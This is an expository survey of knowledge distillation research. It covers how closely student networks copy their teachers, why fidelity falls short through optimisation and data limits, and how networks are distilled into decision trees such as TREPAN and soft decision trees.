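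An experiment by d'Ascoli and colleagues (2019), described by both Neyshabur and Bachmann et al., also gives direct evidence that ordinary training misses good fully connected networks. They trained a convolutional network for a while, rewrote it as a fully connected one, and continued training it without the convolutional restrictions. It performed well if it had spent long enough as a convolutional network. Good weights for the fully connected form therefore existed, but gradient descent seldom reaches them from a random start. At least for large fully connected networks, the problem is the training rather than a lack of capacity.

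### Networks that do without convolution

Other researchers have trained convolution-free networks to much higher accuracies than the students reached. Lin and colleagues had already achieved about 78% in 2015, without a teacher, using a network with several hidden layers. They alternated layers of 4,000 nonlinear units with linear layers of 1,000, pretrained each layer to reconstruct its input, and used deformed copies of the training pictures.

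Neyshabur did better with only two. He changed the training of the fully connected version of his shallow network, which had 256 million parameters, to drive most of the weights to zero. Each step makes the usual correction and also moves every weight slightly towards zero, then sets any weight below a threshold to exactly zero. Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 85.19%. Although the method contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, most of the surviving weights in a typical first-layer unit belonged to pixels close together. The first layer also had fewer nonzero weights than in the version with local connections built in.

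This result weakens the case that networks with two hidden layers and no convolution are inherently poor at the task. The best student of that depth had reached 74.3% with the help of a teacher. But Neyshabur's network started with eight times as many parameters and was still 2.5 points behind the student with one convolutional layer. Nobody appears to have combined his training method with distillation, though that would be an obvious experiment. None of this work improves on the 70.2% that Urban and colleagues reached with a single hidden layer and no convolution.

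A teacher might also pass on some of what convolution provides. In *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation* (2023), distillation made an image transformer's outputs respond more consistently to shifts of the picture. Transformers are deep networks in which the parts of an input exchange information at every layer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into square patches and fed them to a transformer. After training on a large collection of pictures, it compared very well with the best convolutional networks.

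Patches still build in some local structure, since the network processes all the pixels in a patch together. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this structure by treating every pixel as a separate part, with no information about which pixels were neighbours. A transformer with 12 layers and about 22 million parameters reached 86.4% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, compared with 83.7% when it used 2 × 2 patches. The transformer applies the same weights to every pixel, so it keeps the weight sharing that Neyshabur's locally connected networks had given up. Perhaps a network needs only one of the two restrictions, local connections or weight sharing, which may reconcile this result with Neyshabur's finding that local connections matter most. Nguyen and colleagues judged removing both "not yet feasible" in their own experiments.

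Bachmann and colleagues removed both. Their networks were fully connected throughout, apart from shortcuts that carry each block's input past it. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, one with six blocks reached 75.4%, while a standard convolutional network reached 93.2%. A network trained first on the 12 million pictures of ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 94.2%, or 95.5% when they averaged its logits over 100 random crops of each test picture. Both figures are higher than the 93.8% of the 16-network teacher ensemble, so a network can reach the teacher's accuracy without convolution.

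However, it was far from shallow, with 12 blocks and 124 million parameters, and it depended heavily on altered pictures. Bachmann and colleagues also trained a six-block version on the same 12 million pictures. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.9% without mirroring, cropping or blending the training pictures, and 91.5% with these alterations, which also made its first-layer weights more local. From the altered pictures, the network learned properties of images that are built into a convolutional layer. This was not enough for the harder pictures in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and objects that are often off-centre. The 12-block network reached 51.5% there, even with 100 crops per picture, compared with 69.7% for a modest convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone, though at a higher resolution.

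## An identical student that still disagrees with its teacher

The shallow image students may have failed because they were too small, or because training did not find the right weights. Stanton and colleagues avoided the first problem by using self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as its teacher and so can, in principle, match it perfectly. They also trained the students only on the teacher's outputs, so that the true labels could not cause disagreement between student and teacher.

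On an easy task, the student did become a near-perfect copy. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, and it classified 84% to 86% of the test pictures correctly. The transfer set combined the 60,000 MNIST training pictures with others from EMNIST, a collection of about 700,000 handwritten characters. With enough of these pictures, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of the test set.

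The same method fell well short on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network with shortcuts around its blocks. Stanton and colleagues had no more photographs from the same source, so they added up to 50,000 synthetic images from a generative model to the 50,000 real ones. The student agreed with the teacher on more of the test set as the transfer set grew, but agreement stayed below 80%.

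### How accuracy affects agreement

An agreement of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the two models are. Suppose their accuracies are a and b, and both are right on a share r of the inputs. They agree on those inputs. Exactly one is right on a further a + b − 2r, so they disagree there. Both are wrong on the remaining 1 − a − b + r, where they may or may not choose the same class.

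Agreement is highest when r equals the smaller of a and b and the models always make the same mistake when both are wrong. Agreement is then 1 − |a − b|. It is lowest when r is as small as possible and the models never make the same mistake. If a + b exceeds 1, r is at least a + b − 1, so the models agree on at least that share of inputs.

Two networks that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. This is why Stanton and colleagues trained their LeNet-5 teacher on so few digits. Two models that are each about 85% accurate could agree on as little as 70% of inputs, so 99% agreement is good evidence of copying.

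On harder tasks, the bounds are far apart. The table gives results for ImageNet and for IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, a single network, and the last column follows from the two accuracies.

| Task | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
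| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 50.1–99.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 52.3–98.9% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 59.7–99.0% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 63.4–99.0% |

A control student distilled from a different teacher is a more realistic baseline than the lower bound, because networks that learn the same task separately tend to find the same inputs easy. Stanton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 these control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from general competence.

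Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give exact figures for a similar comparison on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Their control network learned from the labels and had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher, but saw the pictures in a different order. It agreed with the teacher on 84.7% of the test pictures, and a distilled student agreed on 84.9%, so distillation removed hardly any of the disagreement.

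That teacher had classified 99.98% of its training pictures correctly and with great confidence, so its outputs on them were almost the same as the labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained a teacher on heavily altered pictures, and it classified only 84% of them correctly. The distilled student agreed with this second teacher on 86.4% of the test pictures, while the control agreed with it on 80.4%, so distillation removed nearly a third of the disagreement. Students can evidently copy more when the teacher's outputs differ from the labels.

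Most of the copying was of the teacher's mistakes. On test pictures that the second teacher got wrong, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than on pictures it got right. Part of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, since a competent control already agrees with the teacher on most of the pictures that the teacher gets right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see a safety risk, because a student may pick up a teacher's harmful behaviour. But copied mistakes are also useful to someone who wants to study a teacher through its student.

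Students can substantially copy their teachers in other fields too. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Distillation reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student for all 30 pairs of networks, by more than half on average.

### Capacity, architecture and data

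When the teacher is an ensemble, the student's architecture no longer guarantees that it can copy the teacher perfectly. Stanton and colleagues used five ResNet-56 networks as a teacher for a single ResNet-56, so they had to test capacity separately. Giving students more layers than the individual teacher networks raised agreement by two or three points at most. Students also matched larger ensembles more closely, as the table shows for ImageNet and IMDB. If capacity were the main obstacle, one would expect an average of five networks to be harder to copy than a single network.

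The disagreement also appeared in networks other than ResNets. With VGG-16, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, agreement never exceeded 85%. The IMDB models, which were recurrent networks that read a text word by word, disagreed on about as many inputs as the image models.

Stanton and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a shortage of teacher outputs was the main reason the students disagreed with their teacher, because adding variety to the transfer set helped so little. They tried many ways of altering the set for the five-network teacher, including rotations, colour changes, synthetic pictures and blends of two pictures. The best, blending at a temperature of 4, reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for plain mirroring and cropping at the same temperature. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers made the students worse.

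They found that raising the temperature from 1 to 4 helped the student copy its teacher more than most changes to the pictures did. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced copying, but the loss they describe mixes in the true labels and omits the usual factor of T², so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's influence relative to the labels. The two results may therefore not conflict.

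Another possible reason for the disagreement is that the students were trained on the wrong images. A teacher's outputs on its own training data may poorly predict its behaviour on other data, as Ba and Caruana suspected with speech. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or both. Students distilled on the half their teachers hadn't seen agreed with them more often than students distilled on the teachers' own half, but were less accurate. The new images improved agreement only slightly, and even the best agreement was only about 85%.

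### Failure on the transfer set

Optimisation was the remaining possible cause, so Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the transfer set itself. ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly there when the images were only mirrored and cropped. With 50,000 synthetic images in the transfer set, agreement fell to 95% in self-distillation. When they combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, it fell to 60%.

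Yet the students with the most varied transfer set agreed with the teacher on new pictures more often than some students that had matched it better during training. A varied transfer set specifies the teacher's function more fully but is harder to fit. Stanton and colleagues call optimisation the root cause of low fidelity, which seems slightly too strong for ResNet-56. When the transfer set held ordinary pictures, the student matched the teacher on those pictures and still disagreed on others, which is a shortage of information by their own definition. Optimisation becomes the obstacle when an experimenter tries to supply that information with a more varied transfer set.

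The evidence that optimisation is at fault is clearer for ResNet-20, a smaller network. The student could not match a teacher of identical design on the transfer set, even when mirroring and cropping were the only data augmentation. For this experiment, Stanton and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which accumulates statistics during training and can make two networks with identical weights give different outputs. After the change, copying the teacher's weights would certainly have produced a perfect student.

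Ordinary training did not come close to producing a student that matched its teacher. After 300 epochs (passes through the data), the two agreed on 78.95% of the transfer set. After 5,000 epochs they agreed on 83.3%, with most of that gain in the first 1,000. Even if agreement kept rising at the slow rate seen after that, the student would need tens of thousands more epochs to match the teacher. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, reduced agreement.

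Stanton and colleagues then gave the student a head start. Write θₜ for the teacher's final weights and θᵣ for a set of random weights. They started the student at

λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ,

so that λ = 0 is an ordinary random start and λ = 1 is the finished teacher. With λ at 0.25, training still ended at a poor student that often disagreed with the teacher. At 0.375, the student reached nearly 100% agreement.

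The loss is like a landscape with many valleys. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, and only the closer start led into the teacher's valley. Many other valleys are just as good as the teacher's, because reordering the filters within a layer, and reordering the next layer's input weights to match, gives a different set of weights with exactly the same outputs. Training from a random start did not reach any of these valleys.

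Starting students from the teacher's initial weights did not help. Over ten trials, these students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of the test set, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other weights. Starting weights help only if they come from the trained teacher, so this method is of no use for training a student of a different form.

### Beating the teacher by failing to copy it

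In the table, the students of single teachers were slightly more accurate than their teachers, whereas a perfect copy would have had the same accuracy. The ImageNet student beat its teacher by half a point, so by the upper bound on agreement it had to disagree with its teacher on at least 0.5% of inputs. It disagreed on 14.5%, so nearly all of the disagreement brought no net gain in accuracy.

Increasing fidelity can therefore reduce accuracy. In self-distillation on CIFAR-100, a larger transfer set increased the student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, a larger transfer set slightly raised both agreement and accuracy, because the ensemble was much more accurate than a single network and the student had more to gain from copying it.

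Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students often exaggerate their teacher's high or low confidence. They compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the teacher's preferred class, input by input, in more than 20 settings. On images where the teacher had low confidence, the student usually had even less. In most of the language settings, the student was even more confident on inputs where the teacher was already confident. These exaggerations appeared in self-distillation, and often on the training data.

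They trace the pattern to the order in which gradient descent learns. In linear regression, it learns fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most. After training for a time t, the weight along a direction has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final value, where λ now measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. A teacher trained for t = 3 has learned 95% of the weight along a direction with λ = 1, but only 26% along one with λ = 0.1. A student trained for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns those same fractions of the teacher's weights, so it reaches only 90% and 7% of the full values.

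The student relies less on the weak direction than its teacher does. If that direction is mostly noise, this makes the student more accurate. In this linear example, the student would converge on the teacher if it trained for long enough. A deep student isn't guaranteed to do so, though Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar bias in small deep networks.

### The case for patience

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, are more optimistic about copying. They argue that distillation should match the student's function to the teacher's by showing both the same altered picture each time and training for far longer than usual. Many engineers save computation by recording the teacher's output once per picture and showing the student different crops of that picture. On ImageNet, students trained on recorded outputs began to overfit after 600 epochs, but those that saw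 the same views as the teacher kept improving.

The teacher was a large ResNet that needed about ten times as much computation as the student, a ResNet-50. On four smaller datasets, the student matched the teacher's accuracy after training runs of up to a million epochs. On ImageNet, it reached 82.3% after 9,600 epochs, compared with 83.0% for the teacher. Beyer and colleagues also trained a classifier of pet breeds using only photographs of food, which the teacher labelled as if they were pets. It correctly identified the breed of roughly 30% of real pets, even though there were 37 breeds.

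This is impressive compression, but Beyer and colleagues measured only accuracy. A student with 82.3% accuracy and a teacher with 83.0% could agree on anywhere from 65.3% to 99.3% of pictures. Stanton and colleagues tested several of the same techniques, including consistent views, blended pictures and longer training, and found that they improved accuracy but left a large gap in fidelity.

Stanton and colleagues' tests do not rule out success with longer training. Five thousand epochs on CIFAR-100 show the student about 250 million images, counting repeats, whereas the longest ImageNet run by Beyer and colleagues used about 12 billion. Beyer and colleagues also found that Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser than Adam, reached the same accuracy in 1,200 epochs as Adam did in 4,800. Like Stanton and colleagues, they suspected that copying a whole function is a hard optimisation problem. The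 obvious experiment is to measure agreement after one of Beyer and colleagues' very long runs, alongside a control student.

### Small datasets and language models

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025), students had the same architecture as their teachers but trained on less data. Their fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, never reached 100%. But the larger a distilled student's advantage in fidelity over a student trained on labels, the larger its advantage in accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of distillation is associated with closer copying, though perfect copying is unnecessary.

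The effect was largest when data were scarce. Students trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100 reached 35.4% accuracy with ordinary labels and about 60.8% with a teacher. Spreading some of each label's probability evenly over the wrong classes, without a teacher, added only 0.4 points. With the full dataset, the teacher's advantage over labels was 2.1 points. This fits the results with ensembles, since copying helps when the teacher has learned much more than the student could learn by itself.

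The correlation is partly arithmetic, though. A network trained on all the labels reached 74.4% accuracy. With a teacher that accurate, a student at 35.4% can agree on at most 61% of pictures, and a student at 60.8% can agree on at most 86%. Raising a student's accuracy therefore makes higher agreement possible whether or not the student copies anything specific to its teacher. A control student with the same accuracy but a different teacher would show how much of the correlation remains once accuracy is accounted for.

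Accuracy and fidelity are less closely connected in language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. On two sets of arithmetic problems, small students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% and 94.5% of answers. But across six sets of mathematical problems, students' performance had no significant correlation with their agreement with the teacher on four sets, and a negative correlation on the other two.

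Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote before their answers. They used BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words two texts share. Distillation raised the score, but how closely a student's reasoning matched its teacher's was almost unrelated to how well the student performed. BLEU is crude because two texts can make the same argument in different words. A second measure, based on numerical representations of the meaning of sentences, ranked the results almost identically. Neither measure can establish whether the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

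### When the student is meant as an explanation

An engineer who wants a fast classifier can ignore most of these disagreements if accuracy holds up, but someone who uses the student to explain the teacher cannot. If the two disagree on one input in seven, a rule that holds throughout the student may fail in the teacher, and the student's accuracy won't show where. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not count as sufficient evidence of successful distillation. An explanation requires, at minimum, measuring how often the student agrees with the teacher on fresh inputs and comparing that with a control student's agreement.

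How much the control matters depends on what the reader wants to explain. A scientist looking for structure in medical data may be satisfied with a student that behaves like any competent network, since the structure is in the data. An auditor needs the control because they have to explain one particular network.

One can easily check a single decision by running the teacher and student on the same input. If they disagree, the student cannot explain the teacher's answer, and even if they agree, they may have reached it differently. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation made the internal features of image students more like the teacher's, but often had the opposite effect in language models. In Stanton and colleagues' shared-start experiment, internal similarity rose slightly but agreement did not change.

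A decision tree or rule list has the further disadvantage that one small enough to read may be unable to compute the teacher's function. But the algorithms that fit trees do not descend the same loss landscape as a neural network, so the optimisation failure found in ResNets may not carry over to them.

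## Handwritten digits: a decision tree as the student

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each test, starting with the one at the root, sends the input down one of two branches, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. In an ordinary tree, each test checks a single feature, such as whether a patient is over 60. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, call trees the gold standard of interpretability and note that a classic 2001 survey gave them an A+.

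A network with one hidden layer is much harder to read than a decision tree. Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that a person can see what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, because its weights apply directly to the input, and what a unit in the last hidden layer does, because its weights lead directly to the scores. In the layers between, neither is clear. With only one hidden layer, there are no middle layers, but whether one unit changes the decision still depends on the total from all the others, and a wide network has very many of them. Networks also rely on a very large number of weak regularities in the data, and nothing in the weights separates the real ones from accidents of the training sample.

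A tree can contain thousands of tests too, but each input goes through only a few of them. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, and any one input goes through ten. So a single decision is easy to explain, even when the whole tree is too large to understand.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying a network

Craven and Shavlik distilled networks into trees in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units, but Craven and Shavlik already considered them too hard to interpret.

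Programs that grow trees usually run short of data. Every split divides the training examples between two branches, so the program has to choose the lower tests from a handful of examples. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, gets round this by querying the network:

1. Label every training example with the class that the network gives it.
2. Find the leaf where further tests could improve fidelity most. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
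3. Collect at least 1,000 examples that would reach this leaf. If there are too few in the training set, generate more by drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests higher up, and have the network classify them.
4. Choose the test that best separates the classes, then return to step 2.

A node stays a leaf if the queries show that almost every input reaching it belongs to one class. The tree stops growing once it has 15 tests. A test may combine several conditions, for example by requiring at least two out of three, so one node can replace several single-condition nodes.

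Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the true labels. The last column gives the range of possible agreement between the network and the extracted tree, given their accuracies.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Agreement with network | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 66.3–97.3% |
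| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 78.2–97.0% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 85.5–97.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83.0–98.6% |

The extracted trees were also small, averaging 9 to 12 tests. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests and C4.5's had 155, although TREPAN's tests were more complicated. Agreement was high on heart disease and votes but fairly low on promoters. Craven and Shavlik had no control, such as a tree extracted from another network.

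One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature separately when generating examples, so it can produce combinations that never occur in real data, and the tree may use some of its few tests on them. Still, the method treats the network as a black box, so it works on any classifier. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes several extensions, and *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies a similar algorithm to language models in a study of gender bias.

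TREPAN suits tasks whose features are meaningful on their own, such as a medical measurement or a vote on a bill. A single pixel of a handwritten digit means almost nothing, so a readable tree for digits needs tests that use the whole image.

### How a soft decision tree works

Frosst and Hinton gave every internal node a filter, with one weight for each pixel. Node i multiplies the picture x by its filter wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

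pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1, which makes the decision less soft.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the root sends a picture right with probability 0.6, and the next node on that side sends it to either of two leaves with equal probability. Each of those leaves then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the node on the left sends the picture to one of its leaves with probability 0.95, that leaf has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

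Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because they give the same answer for every picture. To classify a picture, one can average the leaves' class probabilities, weighted by path probability, or use only the most probable leaf. Averaging is marginally more accurate, but explaining the result would involve every filter in the tree, so Frosst and Hinton use the most probable leaf. In the example above, this is the leaf on the left, even though the root gives the right branch a higher probability. Such cases would complicate the explanation, but they should be uncommon when the branch probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

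Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target and each leaf's distribution, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₖ^ℓ.

Here, P^ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Tₖ is the target probability for class k, and Qₖ^ℓ is the leaf's probability for that class. This formula follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed formula must contain an error, because it takes an extra logarithm of a negative sum, which is undefined in the real numbers.

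Suppose a tree with one filter and two leaves has to tell 3s from 8s. The left leaf gives 8 a probability of 0.2, and the right leaf gives it 0.9. For one picture, the teacher's probability for 8 is 0.95, and the filter sends the picture right with probability 0.8. The cross-entropy is 1.54 at the left leaf and 0.22 at the right, so the loss is 0.2 × 1.54 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 0.48. Training can reduce the loss by changing the filter so that the picture goes right more often, or by moving the leaves' probabilities closer to the teacher's.

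Most programs that build decision trees choose one test at a time. Frosst and Hinton fixed the size of the tree in advance and trained all its filters and leaves together by gradient descent, so their tree can have the same optimisation problems as a network. Some nodes began sending nearly every picture the same way. The sigmoid is almost flat where this happens, so training could hardly correct them.

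The remedy was a penalty on unbalanced nodes. For each node, let α be the average probability of going right, with each picture weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty is

−λ(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)),

where λ sets its strength. Leaving λ aside, the penalty is 0.69 when the node divides pictures evenly and 2.31 when it sends 99% of them right. An even split makes less sense lower down, where a node may see mostly 3s and a few 8s, so Frosst and Hinton halved the penalty at each level. They also estimated α over a longer stretch of training for deeper nodes, which see fewer pictures. Both changes improved accuracy considerably.

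### Accuracy on digits, board games and letters

Besides MNIST, Frosst and Hinton tried Connect4, where the task is to predict a game's outcome from a board position, and Letter, where it is to identify capital letters from numerical measurements of their shape.

| Task | Depth of tree | Trained on labels | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
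| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The MNIST teacher was a convolutional network, and the tree's training targets combined the network's predictions with the true labels. Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and teacher on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter, where the teacher was an ensemble.

Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the trees agreed with the teacher, but the accuracies set limits. On the 10,000 MNIST test pictures, the distilled tree must have disagreed with the teacher on 245 to 403, and the tree trained on labels must have disagreed on 476 to 634. The distilled tree was certainly closer to the teacher, but this follows from its higher accuracy alone and doesn't show whether it copied any of the teacher's 79 mistakes. On Letter, the tree and teacher must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the test set.

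A shortage of data probably explains part of the shortfall. A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters and 256 leaves, or about 203,000 parameters on MNIST. If it divides the 60,000 training pictures evenly, each of the 128 lowest filters has only about 470 pictures to learn its 785 parameters from. Frosst and Hinton note that this makes soft trees start to overfit at smaller sizes than networks do. The handicap is large, since Papamakarios's small MNIST network reached 97.14% on true labels with only about 41,000 parameters.

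Frosst and Hinton suggest having the teacher label a much larger set of pictures, real or synthetic. Their MNIST targets included true labels, so that experiment evidently did not use unlabelled pictures. They do not report how well the tree fitted the teacher on the training pictures, or whether deeper trees did better. We therefore cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the tree's capacity and how much from its training.

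### Can anyone read the result?

To explain one decision of the MNIST tree, a reader has to follow eight filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 numbers. That is far fewer than in the whole tree, but far more than in a short list of rules. The filters are easier to understand when displayed as pictures. In a tree of depth 4 that Frosst and Hinton show, one of the lowest nodes receives mainly 3s and 8s, and its filter tests for ink in the two places that would turn a 3 into an 8. On Connect4, the filter at the root separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

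These examples make sense, but they may be among the easier ones to interpret. A filter near the top of the MNIST tree has to separate mixed groups of digits, and its weighted sum can be the same for very different pictures. Each node is in effect a hidden unit that works directly on the pixels. The tree is easier to follow than a shallow network of 255 such units because only eight of its nodes lie on the chosen path. Frosst and Hinton did not test whether people could use the filters to predict the tree's decisions or find its errors.

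They intended the tree to replace the network, so its explanations don't depend on fidelity to the network. The tree's filters show how it makes its decisions, even when the network would have classified a digit differently. But the tree is less accurate, with 324 errors on the MNIST test set compared with the network's 79. Someone who keeps using the network and reads the tree as an explanation of it keeps the network's accuracy, but some of the explanations will be wrong.

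Making a tree's tests easier to read can reduce its fidelity. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a tree that imitates strategies computed by a game solver. Its designers restricted each node to 5 of 156 summary features so that a reader could see everything the node used. The restricted tree matched the solver less closely than versions with unrestricted nodes, which used the other features to make many small corrections. These corrections resemble the weak regularities that Frosst and Hinton blame for making networks hard to explain.

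But adding capacity does not always improve fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that controls a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for a random forest of 100 much larger trees. On a looser measure that counts the top three actions, the single tree scored 99.9%. The forest could represent far more functions, so its lower score is presumably due to how the fitting procedure used that capacity.

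Trees can also be useful when they are too large for anyone to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A person can still see which features the tests use most often (distance to the nearest target accounted for 18%), and a program can check properties of the whole tree.

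Students that control something face a further difficulty, because their actions affect which inputs they receive next. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on the effect of a student's errors. If a student errs on a share ε of the inputs its teacher receives, its extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is 100, as much as if the student erred at every step. A student that closely matches its teacher on the teacher's own inputs may therefore still behave differently once it is in control.

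### Finding a small tree

Some functions need a very large tree. One example outputs 1 if an odd number of its 20 binary inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. Changing any input changes the answer, so a tree that tests one input at a time has to test all 20 on every path, which takes 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. Any path that leaves an input untested gives the wrong answer half the time, so a much smaller tree is a poor approximation too. Yet a network with one hidden layer of about 20 ReLU units can compute this function by adding up the inputs and working from the total. A small student tree lacks the capacity to represent this function, so no training method could help.

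Even if a small tree exists, finding it may be impractical. Koch and colleagues considered a function that some tree of a given size is known to compute. They proved that it is NP-hard to find a tree that is no larger and matches the function on all but a small fixed share of inputs, even with random examples and the ability to query the function on any input.

Koch and colleagues base their proof on a graph problem. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. For a graph with n vertices, they define a function of n bits, one per vertex, that outputs 1 if exactly two bits are on and an edge joins those two vertices, and 0 otherwise. In any decision tree that computes this function, the vertices tested on the path followed by the all-zeros input must form a vertex cover. If the path tested neither end of some edge,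 the input with only that edge's two bits on would reach the same leaf, although the function outputs 1 for that input and 0 for the all-zeros input.

A small tree thus requires a small vertex cover, and a small cover also allows a small tree. Koch and colleagues modify the function to tie the two sizes together more closely. We could then use an efficient program for finding the smallest tree to tell whether a graph has a small vertex cover. To handle trees that are only approximately right, they find a limited set of inputs that forces any accurate tree to be large, and concentrate the examples on those inputs.

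Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* that the task remains NP-hard even if the tree may be twice as large as necessary, or larger by any other constant factor. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm is much faster than exhaustive methods, but for n features and a target tree of size s, it can produce a tree as large as n^(O(log s)). With 100 features and a target of size 16, ignoring constants, that is a tree of size 100⁴, or 100 million, which nobody could read.

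These are worst-case results, and real networks may be easier. If the inputs are spread uniformly over all combinations of bits, a query algorithm from 2022 finds a suitable tree in almost polynomial time. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice. They cite tests in which solvers for one broad class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because hardware improved.

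### Using what the network has already worked out

TREPAN uses only the network's answers, but an engineer usually has its weights too. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines a version of the task in which the program receives the network itself and a random sample of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must return a model that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of new inputs.

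Access to the network's weights cannot always help, because Koch and colleagues' hardness result holds even if the program receives an explicit description of the function, and the weights are one such description. Boix-Adserà therefore adds an assumption about how the network stores its intermediate results.

Suppose the network computes the same function as some small tree with binary features. Each path from the root corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "feature 3 is on and feature 7 is off". Boix-Adserà assumes that the network encodes every such set of conditions linearly. In other words, some weighted sum of its hidden activations equals 1 whenever the conditions hold and 0 whenever they do not, and the weights in that sum are not too large. Researchers have found many high-level features encoded in roughly this way, and Boix-Adserà uses the assumption to recover the tree:

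1. List every single condition. With 100 features there are 200, since each feature can be on or off.
2. For each one, train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations fitted to indicate whether the condition holds. Discard conditions whose probes fit badly.
3. Extend each surviving condition with every possible further condition, test the results with new probes, and continue down to the depth of the tree.
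4. Assemble the surviving paths into the tree of the permitted size that agrees best with the network. A standard technique called dynamic programming does this efficiently.

The search stays manageable because activations and weights of limited size can together encode only so many sets of conditions. Boix-Adserà proves an upper limit on this number for each depth, so most candidates must fail their probes.

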